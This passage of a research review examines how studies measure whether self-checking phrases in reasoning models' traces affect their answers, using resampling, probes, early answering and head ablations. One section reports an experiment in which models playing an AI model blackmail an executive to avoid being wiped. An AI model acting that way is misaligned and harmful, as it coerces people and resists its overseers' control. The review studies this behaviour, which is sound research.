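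The tests so far take the text of the trace as given, but a self-verification phrase may matter mainly because of what the model writes next. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Thought Anchors* by having the model write the rest of the trace 100 times from just before each sentence and 100 times from just after it, then comparing the answers.

When a model starts again from just before a sentence, it often writes the same thing in other words. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original, as judged by an embedding model. They defined the importance of a sentence as

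importance = Σ_a p_without(a) × ln( p_without(a) / p_with(a) )

where p_with(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a after the original sentence, and p_without(a) is the share after a different one. If 80% of continuations end in 408 and 20% in 398 with the sentence, and the split is 50–50 without it, the importance is about 0.22. If the sentence makes no difference, it is zero.

Bogdan and colleagues applied this test to 20 traces by a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output, one right and one wrong for each of ten hard mathematics problems. GPT-4o sorted the sentences by what they did. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked from an earlier step, had the highest importance, while those that computed something or recalled a fact had less. When the researchers used early answering on the same traces instead, the sentences that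 computed something had the highest importance.

This scheme classes a sentence such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier" as doubt and puts sentences that verify a calculation in a separate, rarer category. The sample also favored sentences that could affect the answer. The model solved each of the ten problems between 25% and 75% of the time, so there were many errors to catch. Bogdan and colleagues also left out everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, so the sample would probably not have included a late confirmatory check like the one in the octagon problem.

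In one of the traces, the model rechecks a wrong answer and corrects it. The question is how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first arrives at 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and a zero at the front does not count. The model decides to recheck in sentence 12. In sentence 13, which Bogdan and Macar quote in a summary of the work, it considers converting the number to decimal first. It gets 419,430, calculates that this needs 19 binary digits, and notes the conflict with 20. After verifying the arithmetic, it explains in sentence 66 that it had counted a leading zero.

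The share of continuations with the right answer fell steadily up to sentence 12, where the model decided to recheck, and rose sharply at sentence 13, where it chose a different method that did not share the first one's flaw. The improvement therefore came with the new method rather than the decision to recheck, but that decision still affected the later text. When Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to sentence 12, so that later sentences could not draw on it directly, the effect was especially strong on the sentences where the model noted the conflict and explained it. They chose this single trace as an illustration, but it shows how a recheck can matter without containing any calculation.

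### Why the tests disagree

The six-sentence check from the earlier multiplication example, which turned 398 into 408, shows how a phrase can look useless in one test and decisive in another. The table gives the effect of two of its sentences on the probability of 408, again with invented numbers:

| Sentence | Answer at once, with and without it | Delete it, keep the later text | Write the rest again, with and without it |
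|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, let me re-check that. | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 340 + 68 = 408. | 0.74 | 0 | 0.01 |

As before, the phrase has no effect when the model has to answer immediately. Deleting it from the finished trace doesn't change the answer either, because the recomputation is still there. But if the model has to generate the rest of the trace without the phrase, it usually keeps 398 as its answer and stops.

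The sum has different effects. It greatly affects an immediate answer because it makes 408 available. Deleting it changes nothing as long as "The product is 408" still follows. When the model rewrites the rest, it hardly matters whether this sentence comes next, because a model that has just written 340 and 68 will almost always add them.

These numbers can all be correct because the methods measure different things. Altering or deleting text measures what the model uses when it reads a given trace, whereas resampling measures how a sentence changes what the model writes afterward. Resampling is the more relevant test for a phrase that only serves to start a check, while altering the numbers is more informative about the content of a check the model has already written.

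*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* similarly distinguishes effects within one fixed trace from effects on the traces a model might have written. Its method removes one unit, keeps the later text word for word, and measures how much less likely each later unit becomes. This can show that a "wait" made the next calculation more likely, but not what the model would have written instead. The method needs less compute than resampling because the number of runs through the model grows linearly with the number of units, and the model generates no new text. Resampling a trace of 144 sentences, the average in *Thought Anchors*, can take about 14,400 continuations, many of them thousands of tokens long.

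Resampling can also undervalue a check. Suppose a model reliably re-checks every sum. If a researcher replaces its "let me re-check" with something else, the model will check one or two sentences later, and the original phrase will seem to have made no difference. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that a step can be logically necessary and still have no measured effect, because the model would have produced it, or an equivalent, anyway. A check that scores zero may therefore be useless, or it may be one that the model always makes.

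### Ideas that return and edits that do not fit

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, remove an idea repeatedly because it can reappear later in the reasoning. After each new continuation, they find the sentence closest in meaning to the one they removed. If it is close enough, they resample from that point. An idea's resilience is the number of rounds it takes before the idea stops reappearing. They measure importance only on continuations in which the idea never reappears.

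In the main tests, the model plays an AI assistant that learns from company emails that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. In 80 traces by four open-weight reasoning models, all ending in blackmail, the ordinary measure of importance gave similar values for every kind of sentence. Under the stricter measure, sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had the largest effects, while statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after one to four rounds and had almost no effect. Nobody seems to have published resilience scores for self-verification phrases on mathematics problems. Such scores would help to distinguish a useless check from one that the model always makes.

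Macar and colleagues also compared inserted sentences with sentences the model could have written itself at that point. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, a request to pause or ethical concerns, which they wrote by hand or took from another model or from a different trace by the same model. On average, these changed the rate of blackmail very little. The effects were much larger when they let the model continue from the same point and selected a sentence with the intended meaning, and in some cases blackmail stopped altogether.

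Handwritten insertions may have little effect partly because models ignore sentences that do not fit. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 24.5% of the handwritten sentences, compared with 11.4% of its own. In one trace, after "Actually, I'm not sure about this" was inserted, the model kept discussing who held the keycard to the server room. So if a handwritten doubt has no effect, researchers cannot conclude that the model's own doubts are equally weak.

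Altered numbers are also unnatural text. If a trace reads "340 + 68 = 411", the model may correct the error and answer 408. The altered sentence will then score close to zero and count as decorative, even though the model has just done the addition itself. Steps can therefore appear more decorative in this kind of test when the model is better at correcting errors.

These tests also cannot measure a check that a model fails to make. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favors option B. They used 40 questions on which the hint made the model noticeably more likely to choose that option. With the hint, "Wait" appeared 30% less often. When they moved the beginning of a hinted trace to a prompt without the hint, the model still became more likely to choose the wrong option,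 and each additional sentence they moved usually increased that likelihood a little. The hint may therefore work partly by making the model skip checks it would otherwise have made, which a study that starts from the checks in a trace would miss.

### Judging importance by reading

These tests take a lot of compute, so it would help if a person or another model could tell which checks matter by reading them. Du and colleagues tested whether models can do this. They split traces into paragraphs, had the model continue 50 times from each break, and recorded the share of continuations that reached the original trace's answer. A paragraph's effect is the change in that share from before the paragraph to after it.

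The opening example comes from a single geometry problem. At one point the model writes "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup. Let me check again." This has no effect on its chance of reaching the correct final answer. Later it writes "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." It finds a wrong sign, and the chance rises from about 52% to about 94%. In hindsight the later sentence is more specific, but the trace contains hundreds of paragraphs, and the model suspects errors in several places.

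Du and colleagues called a paragraph consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. With thinking mode off, only 1.8% of Qwen3-1.7B's paragraphs met this standard, and even fewer did with it on. In correct responses written without thinking, paragraphs of doubt and self-checking were the most likely to be consequential. With thinking on, paragraphs of doubt and paragraphs of computation were the most likely. This result agrees with *Thought Anchors* about doubt but gives computation a larger role.

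They then asked four Qwen models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to rate each paragraph's importance from the text. Even the best model scored far below what the measurements allowed. Training the same models on measured importance helped, but mostly for responses that ended in a wrong answer. For problems held out from training, the table shows how many of the paragraphs that the trained models ranked in the top 0.5% were actually consequential. The ceiling comes from ranking paragraphs by half of the measured continuations and testing that ranking against the other half.

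| Response ended in | Trained models | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | 55–60% | about 61% |
| The right answer | 8–16% | 72% |

Picking paragraphs at random would give about 2%, so the text carries some information. But in correct responses, where a reader would look for the check that corrected an error, most of the paragraphs the trained models picked had made little difference. The models may have done better on wrong answers partly because the task was easier, since the paragraph that mattered was often the one that stated the final answer.

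## Following the model's answer before, during and after a check

The tests above score one piece of text at a time. A researcher can also apply early answering after every step of a trace and plot the model's answer at each point. The plot shows what the answer was before a check, whether it changed during the check, and what it was afterward.

### Drawing and reading the curve

Early answering interrupts the trace and forces an answer that the model might not have given at that point without the interruption. A probe avoids this by predicting the model's answer from its internal activations while the trace continues. But a probe is a small classifier that researchers have to train first, and it may learn to detect something other than a settled answer.

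In the multiplication example, the probability of the right answer, 408, might follow any of these paths (the numbers are invented):

| Before the check | During | After | Possible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | rises | 0.95 | The check corrected an error |
| 0.95 | falls | 0.20 | The check spoiled a right answer |
| 0.95 | falls to 0.55 | 0.95 | The model raised a doubt and settled it |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | The check confirmed the answer, or the model only restated it |
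| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | The check missed the error, or the model only restated its answer |

A flat curve is the hardest to interpret because, as explained earlier, an unchanged answer does not show whether the model computed anything.

These interpretations also require a curve that tracks the correct answer. Many studies instead track the model's own final answer, so their curves rise whether a check changes 398 to 408 or 408 to 398, even though only one of those changes corrects an error.

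A probe that detects 408 just before the model writes 408 may have found the model's settled answer or only the next number it will write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used an artificial puzzle with several candidate answers. They trained one probe to predict the candidate the model was about to name and another to predict its final answer, and applied both at the same positions. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, the probes identified that candidate 96.6% of the time and the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance.

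The result reversed when Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions with thinking on. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next letter beat its baseline by 23. Han and colleagues cannot say what caused the reversal, because the model, task, positions and type of probe all differed between the two experiments. Traces with checks often name several candidates, so a study that probes them should include this comparison.

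### Where the answer settles

Researchers often want to find the commitment point, the step after which the early answer no longer changes, but they measure different things. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) uses the first step at which the early answer matches the final one. Across five models, 41–52% of tokens came after that step. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tests separately whether a model can give the right answer at some point and whether it would still give it at every later point tested. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) uses the sentence with the largest rise in confidence.

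An invented trace shows how far apart these can be:

| After sentence | Early answer | Probability of 408 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 398 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 408 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 398 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 408 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 408 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 408 | 0.97 |

The early answer first matches the final one at sentence 2 and stops changing at sentence 4, and confidence in it rises most at sentence 5. If sentence 4 is part of a check that caught the return to 398, measuring redundancy from the first match would count a real correction as redundant text. Some of the 41–52% could be corrections miscounted in this way.

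### A single large jump

Scalena and colleagues cut traces after every sentence for three open-weight models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4. The questions came from MATH-500, AIME 2025, a set of logic puzzles, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. If p_i is the model's confidence after sentence i, their commitment point is

i* = the i for which p_i − p_(i−1) is largest

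Confidence in the answer usually rose in one jump. In gpt-oss-20b's traces, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 needed only 13–23% of its tokens, depending on the question set, for confidence to rise and stay above the halfway mark between its level without any trace and its level after the full one. gpt-oss-20b needed 43–68%. A later check could still have lowered confidence, but not below that mark.

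gpt-oss-20b did revise its answers, but mostly before the commitment point. Before that point, it often held another answer with some confidence and later dropped it. On MATH-500, traces with such a change were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens compared with 306).

Checks after the commitment point will seem less useful than checks in general, partly because of how that point is defined. When a check changes the model's answer from a confident 398 to a confident 408, the probability of 408 rises steeply, and that rise will often be the largest in the trace. The commitment point then falls inside the check that made the correction, so that check isn't counted among those after the point.

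Scalena and colleagues also counted sentences with a word such as "wait", "but" or "check" among their first three words. These sentences were about equally common before and after the point, and no word became consistently more or less common across the three models. A reader therefore cannot tell from the word "wait" whether the model has settled on an answer.

Models also differ in what follows a "wait". In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) compared two 32-billion-parameter models built on Qwen2.5. One was then trained on about 800,000 examples and the other on about 1,000. Before the largest jump in the probability of the right answer, the model trained on fewer examples wrote "wait" about 1.5 times as often as the other. But in the model trained on more examples, a "wait" in that part of the trace was about four times as likely to be followed within 384 tokens by a rise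 in that probability of more than 80 percentage points. Hwang and colleagues stress that these are correlations, so the word may not have caused the rise.

### Damaging the text on either side

To test whether the text after the commitment point matters, Scalena and colleagues changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces by up to 5 in either direction and asked for the answer again. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

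| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the point | Altered after the point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The answer clearly depended more on the earlier text, but the two conditions were not equal. The model could still read all the intact working before the point when the later text was damaged, whereas when the earlier text was damaged, the experimenters had cut everything after the point, including any check that might have exposed the altered numbers.

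The experiment therefore shows that the model rarely needed the later checks when the earlier working was sound. To test whether those checks could have repaired a mistake, the experimenters would have had to damage the earlier text and leave the later checks in place, much as Zhao and colleagues do for single sentences in the sufficiency half of their score.

The choice of traces also limits the result. Scalena and colleagues dropped a trace if the model could answer correctly without it, or if the trace raised the model's confidence in the right answer by less than 0.5. Taken literally, the second rule would remove most traces that ended in a wrong answer, including most cases in which a check missed an error or changed a right answer to a wrong one.

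They also dropped traces in which a different early answer began with the same token as the final one, because their confidence measure uses only the first token and could not distinguish 420 from 49 when both began with the token "4". This removed about 9% of traces overall, but 57% of Gemma 4's traces on AIME 2025. It could also remove traces that correct 418 to 408, even though a wrong later digit is the kind of error a check should catch.

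### Easy and hard questions

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared what a model's activations reveal about its answer with what its text reveals. The study used DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond.

Three methods predicted the model's final choice at each stage. A probe combined the activations from all the text so far, early answering forced the model to choose at that point, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a monitor, read the partial trace and said which option the model seemed to favor, if any. On R1's MMLU traces, the probe that combined activations was right 88% of the time, while one that read a single token's activations was right 32% of the time, not much better than chance.

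On the easier questions, the probe and early answering could identify the final choice almost from the start, long before the monitor could. Boppana and colleagues call this reasoning performative because the model writes as if it were still working out an answer it can already give. In one example, R1 had to explain the term "New World Order". The probe assigned one option a probability of more than 90% before the reasoning began, and the probability stayed that high while R1 went through all four options three times.

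Boppana and colleagues found that the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose over the trace at more similar rates on harder questions. For R1, the difference between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227. The monitor was also instructed to withhold a prediction when in doubt, which probably explains some of its delay.

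Scalena and colleagues found that the commitment point depended more on the model than on question difficulty. This is easier to reconcile with the finding in *Reasoning Theater* because they excluded questions that a model can answer without reasoning. Those questions produce much of the performative text in *Reasoning Theater*.

The average curves in *Reasoning Theater* rise gradually on hard questions, whereas Scalena and colleagues found sudden jumps. Both findings can be true, because an average can hide jumps in individual traces. If four traces jump from 0 to 1 at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length, the average climbs in four even steps, although no single trace changed gradually. Garcia found a steady climb when giving a model longer and longer parts of correct solutions, but that climb is also an average and may hide jumps too. A reader therefore needs the curve for an individual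 trace to judge a check in it.

One of R1's traces shows that the model can still correct an answer after the probe gives it high confidence. The question asks what a line of code prints in Python 3. R1 first leaned towards the answer that would be right in Python 2, and after it had gone through the options, the probe gave that answer 90% confidence. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between the two versions and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed too.

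### Do expressions of doubt go with changes of answer?

Boppana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark "inflection points", the paragraphs in which a model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered something. The abstract states that these occur "almost exclusively in responses where probes show large belief shifts", but the published rates show a weaker pattern.

A trace counted as high-confidence if the probe started at 90% or more for the final answer and never fell below that. For MMLU, the number of inflection points per step was:

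| Model | High-confidence traces | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.053 | 0.096 |

The rate was about twice as high in the other traces, but it was far from zero in the high-confidence ones. R1's overall rate was 0.038. If all three figures are averages over steps, about 85% of R1's inflection points and about 72% of its steps fell outside the high-confidence traces. The 85% sounds close to "almost exclusively" partly because most of the steps were in those other traces.

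The comparison also doesn't separate traces with large shifts from traces without them, so a trace in which the probe stayed at 85% throughout would count among the others. Difficulty could also explain the difference, since a hard question may both lower the probe's confidence and lead the model to write "let me reconsider" more often. The rates support only the conclusion that these models express doubt more often in traces where the probe's confidence is lower.

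Boppana and colleagues used timing to examine whether a particular expression of doubt goes with a particular change. They defined a shift as a change of 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading option from one paragraph to the next. They searched the 10 paragraphs after each shift for an inflection point, and also searched for shifts that followed inflection points.

On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift as in windows without one, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS reconsidered after 59% of shifts on MMLU, compared with 35% of windows without a shift, and showed the opposite pattern on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS also showed some sign of inflection points coming before shifts. Changing the window size or the threshold for a shift altered these patterns substantially, and Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no simple local relationship between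 inflection points and shifts.

The size of the window matters because a wide one catches coincidences. GPT-OSS reconsidered in 6.4% of its steps. If those steps were spread at random, the chance that a window of n steps contained at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.064)^n

which is 48% for 10 steps and 96% for 50. With a window of 50 steps, almost every shift would have a reconsideration nearby whether or not the two had anything to do with each other. A very narrow window has the opposite problem, because a real check may need many paragraphs before it changes the answer.

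### Steps chosen because nothing changed

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* has what looks like the strongest evidence that models continue writing after the answer has settled. The paper argues that its 1,704 steps without a change of answer rule out real verification, but whether they do depends on how the researchers picked them.

The study covered nine open-weight models, some ordinary and some trained on R1's traces. After each step, the researchers recorded the probability of the right answer using the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to its intermediate activations to see which token they favor. They flagged a mismatch if this probability was above 0.3 but the right answer had not yet appeared in the text, or if the answer had appeared but the probability was below 0.3. They called a mismatched step "confabulated" if the probability had changed by less than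 0.02. These steps made up 58.0% of the 168,302 mismatches.

The definition selects for stability. A step that raised the probability of 408 from 0.20 to 0.95 would fail the 0.02 test and be excluded, so the lack of revisions in the sample is expected. Most of the sampled steps changed the probability by far less than the cutoff, which the definition did not guarantee, but the researchers had already chosen these steps for changing it little.

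The sample also consists mostly of steps where the model favored the right answer, whose probability averaged 0.851. Even a perfect check would not change those answers, so the absence of revisions does not help distinguish perfect checks from empty ones.

The mismatch rule is also a problem because it excludes re-checks of an answer that the model has already written and still favors, such as 408. The text and the activations agree in that case, so the re-check cannot count as a confabulated step. In 66.3% of the sampled steps, the right answer had a probability above 0.8 but, by the study's own rule, had not yet appeared in the text. Most of the sampled steps therefore cannot be checks on a right answer that the model had already written.

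In one printed example, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces had to say which of five students had the greatest average speed. The probability of the right answer was 0.97 after the first step and hardly changed while the model worked out the five speeds, all correctly. This supports the view that a model's activations can favor an answer before its text derives it. The example doesn't show whether checks work, because the model was writing out the arithmetic for the first time.

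In another example, the written work revealed a problem that the probability curve did not. Llama 3.1 8B gave the right option a probability of at least 0.89 through 15 steps, but its written calculation gave 0.5 metres per second instead of 1.58. It then wrote that its result matched none of the options.

The study has better evidence that the model did not need these steps. When the researchers replaced the text of confabulated steps with other text, final accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, less than when they replaced neighboring or random steps. This shows that the model could still reach its answer without the original text, but not whether that text would have helped the model catch an error if there had been one.

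### Stopping when the answer settles

If nothing useful happened after the commitment point, a model could stop there without losing accuracy. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect the final answer and stopped gpt-oss-20b once the probe had detected it in a set number of consecutive sentences. On MATH-500, stopping after one such sentence saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the original accuracy, while stopping after five saved 26% and kept 98%. On the logic puzzles, stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens and reduced accuracy from 97% to 86%.

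Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 when their probe reached a chosen level of confidence and used the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU, a 95% threshold cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold cut token use by half and also kept 97%.

The lost accuracy may come from corrections the model never got to make, or from probes that stopped the model before its answer had settled. Scalena and colleagues' probes did the latter in 6% of gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500 and in up to 21% of traces in other settings. Stopping early saves tokens either way, but the saving doesn't measure how often the skipped checks would have helped.

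Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, compare stopping and continuing directly. At any point in a trace, let π be the probability that the answer is right if the model stops now, and Φ the probability that it is right if the model continues to the end. The expected gain from continuing is then

Φ − π

An early answer estimates only π. Two traces might each have a 50% chance of ending in the right answer, while the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first and a 25% chance in the second. Continuing then lowers the chance of a right answer by 25 percentage points in the first trace and raises it by the same amount in the second.

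In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces rarely abandoned a right answer, whatever checking it did after reaching it. They found 379 points at which the model had a right answer to a MATH-500 problem, and ran four continuations from each. At 348 of them, all four continuations kept the right answer. On average, continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, mostly because of a few problems.

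At 90 of these points, they also inserted a false correction that began "Wait, I made an error earlier" and gave a wrong answer. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately. When it could continue, it was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. The early-answer curve would have collapsed even though the model was still very likely to finish with the right answer. An early answer can reflect the latest claim in the text more than the answer the model would eventually reach, so a dip doesn't prove that the model has abandoned its answer.

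An accuracy curve can also fall because traces leave the average as they finish. On the harder MATH-500 problems, accuracy among this model's unfinished traces fell by 8.3 percentage points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, because traces with right answers tended to finish early. Among the traces still running at 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose by 8.5 points over the same stretch.

Zhou and colleagues used the answer key to stop each trace at its best point, which let them measure how much accuracy a perfect stopping rule could add. This saved 39% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 for a larger one. Early stopping can therefore reduce token use in these models, but it can improve their accuracy only slightly.

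### Traces, windows and single steps

*Reasoning Theater* presents expressions of doubt as mostly genuine, while the other two studies of settled answers describe much of the later text as having no effect. They seem to disagree, but they compare different things:

| Unit of comparison | Study | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole traces | Boppana and colleagues | About twice as many inflection points per step in less confident traces | Doubt in the text goes with a less certain answer somewhere in the trace |
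| Windows of 10 paragraphs | Boppana and colleagues | Mixed, and sensitive to the window | No dependable link between one expression of doubt and one change |
| Sentences before and after the largest jump | Scalena and colleagues | Similar use of "wait"; confidence stays high afterwards | The word does not show whether the answer is still open |
| Single steps chosen for being flat | *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* | No change of answer | Text can continue while the answer stays the same |

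Expressions of doubt can be more common in less certain traces, as *Reasoning Theater* reports, even if few of them are followed by a change in the model's answer. For example, a model could write "wait" ten times on a hard question and five times on an easy one, but change its answer only once, after a "wait" on the hard question.

None of the three studies separates checks that began with a wrong answer from those that began with a right one. A researcher who did so could track the probability of the right answer in each group. Good checks would raise that probability when the model had been wrong and keep it high when the model had been right. Checks that had no effect would leave it flat in both groups.

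## Looking for recomputation inside the network

Text and answers alone cannot settle whether a model computed anything during a check, but with an open-weight model, researchers can also examine its activations. Good evidence of a real check would be a component that compares the earlier result with something else, such as a newly derived value or a number in the question. Disturbing that component should also change the model's verdict. A probe alone is weaker evidence, since it can detect information that the model never uses.

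A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In every layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms the result. A model needs attention heads to compare a newly computed number with one written earlier, because only they carry information between positions in the text.

### A number game with the target in the question

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, searched for such a component in a Qwen2.5-3B model they had trained, using the method behind R1-Zero, to play a single game. In that game, CountDown, the player combines three or four numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model tried four combinations and marked each "(not 28)", then found that 40 × 14 / 20 is 28 and wrote "(this works)".

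Training made the traces so uniform that the researchers knew where each verdict would appear. They also chose this game because the question states the target number, so they could expect the model to attend to it during verification.

When the model reached a correct solution, 33 of its 576 heads put at least 10% of their attention on the target. All but one of these heads were in roughly the first 22 of the 36 layers. In later layers, the researchers found feed-forward vectors that favor words such as "success" or "failed". They estimated from the weights how strongly each head activates the success vectors, then switched off the highest-scoring heads one by one. The model stopped recognising correct solutions once three heads, all in layer 17, were off.

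They tested this on 300 games that the model had originally solved. With the three heads off, it nearly always marked the right solution as wrong and kept searching, and most of the success vectors became much less active. Switching off the success vectors themselves had a smaller effect: "this works" became less probable but was still the most likely verdict. The three heads meet both conditions, since they attend to the target and the verdict depends on them. But they are not the whole mechanism, because other ways of ranking the heads gave different sets, of up to 17 heads, that also disabled verification.

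The check is narrow, as one of the printed games shows. The numbers were 3, 87 and 38, and the target was 46. The model wrote "87 - 38 - 3 = 116 - 3 = 113 (not 46)". It was right that 113 is not 46, but 87 − 38 − 3 is 46, so it rejected a correct solution because of an arithmetic error. Only recomputation could reveal that error, because comparing the written result with the target does not test the arithmetic.

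The model could also declare success without a match. In the same game, the researchers steered it by adding to its activations a vector that a probe had linked to solved games. The model then reached 52 and wrote "Yes, we got it!"

To test how far these results apply to general models, Lee and colleagues gave the original Qwen2.5-3B, before its training on the game, five worked examples to imitate. Switching off the 33 heads still disabled verification almost completely, at least at first, but switching off the three did so less reliably. Training probably strengthened a mechanism that was already there.

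In a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, trained on R1's traces, the mechanism was spread across many more attention heads. Lee and colleagues had to switch off 351 of the model's 1,920 heads, and even then it usually recovered. It marked a right solution as wrong, then wrote "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." This "wait" introduced a correction, but the experimenters had caused the error by switching off the heads.

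CountDown is also unusual because each problem states the number that a correct solution must reach. When a model checks its answer to 17 × 24, the question doesn't include 408 for comparison. Lee and colleagues suspect that checks based on general knowledge use similar parts of the network, but they have not located those parts.

### Matching digits without redoing the sum

When an attention head finds two matching numbers, both may contain the same mistake. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied this in four non-reasoning models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The models judged short solutions to addition problems, such as one stating that 5 + 8 = 16 and concluding that Jane has 13 apples.

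To judge them, the models relied heavily on what the researchers call consistency heads, whose attention is high when the digits of the sum match those of the conclusion. These heads work well when only one of the two numbers is wrong. If the solution states that 5 + 8 = 16 and that Jane has 16 apples, the digits match and the error passes. Qwen2.5-1.5B judged about 61% of pairs correctly when the error was in the sum alone, but only 12% when it was in both places. (Each pair consisted of a flawed solution and a sound one, and the model had to judge both correctly.)

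All four models could add the two numbers without error. But the comparison took place in the middle layers, and a probe could detect the correct sum only in the higher ones. When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied activations from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B into layer 1, the model's accuracy on the solutions with matching errors improved by around 81% (presumably percentage points). Without this change, the model computed the sum too late to use it in the comparison.

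These models had to give their verdict in a single word. A reasoning model can write "340 + 68 = 408" and then compare 408 with the earlier 398. If it writes "yes, 398" instead, comparing the digits shows a match and misses the error. Written recomputation may therefore matter even when the network can do the sum without writing it out. This is conjecture, since Bertolazzi and colleagues did not test reasoning models or long traces.

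### Knowing that an answer is right before checking it

The probes in the previous section predicted which answer a model would give. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether an answer is correct. They used QwQ-32B and five models trained on R1's traces. They started a new chunk of the trace at words such as "wait", "verify" and "alternatively", then merged chunks until each contained an answer to the whole question. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled each answer right or wrong using the known solution. The probe's only input was the model's activations at the last token of the chunk, which usually came just before the next self-verification phrase.

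The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each figure is the chance that the probe scores a right answer higher than a wrong one, so guessing would give 50%. KnowLogic is a set of logic questions.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82% | 80% | 69% | 56% |
| MATH | 83% | 84% | 76% | 63% |
| KnowLogic | 77% | 74% | 81% | 67% |

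The probes worked fairly well on mathematics, but those trained on mathematics were much weaker on logic. When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested a probe on the same kind of problem, its probabilities were also close to the actual share of right answers. On MATH, the average gap was 3 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model. Probes trained on other problem sets were off by 25 to 31 points on AIME.

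An accurate probability would explain why many checks achieve nothing. In the earlier example of 1,000 checks, the model corrected 18% of wrong answers and made 1% of right ones wrong. At those rates, checking adds 8.5 percentage points of accuracy if half the answers are wrong. If only 5% are wrong, checking gains 0.9 points and loses 0.95, so the model would do slightly better not to check. A check can be redundant in this sense even if the model carries it out in full.

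Zhang and colleagues used the probe to stop the Llama model on MATH at the first answer whose estimated probability of being right exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 85%, the model used about 24% fewer tokens and scored 88.2%, compared with 88.6% without stopping. With a threshold of 90%, it used 19% fewer tokens and lost no accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave an accuracy of about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% when the probe was used to stop at a similar number of tokens.

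In NYU Shanghai's summary for general readers, *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Chen Zhao, one of the researchers, says that "models already have a sense of when they're right" but do not use it. The experiment shows that the models have this information and keep writing anyway, but it does not show why. The reward used to train R1-Zero gave no credit for stopping early, so a model could have this information without having been trained to use it.

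The probe may also have learned something simpler than whether an answer is right. Answers to easy problems are usually right, so a probe that detected only difficulty would do better than chance. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem would help to separate difficulty from correctness.

This matters most for the claim that the activations reveal whether an answer is right before the model has written it. For the Llama model on MATH, the probe was correct 79% of the time at the end of a chunk and about 65% of the time a tenth of the way through. But about 77% of the answers were right, so always predicting "right" would have matched or beaten the probe at nearly every point. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe to give extra weight to the rarer wrong answers, which can lower its overall accuracy, so this comparison doesn't make the probe worthless. Still, its early predictions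 are weak evidence that the activations already contain the outcome of a check.

### Which steps matter

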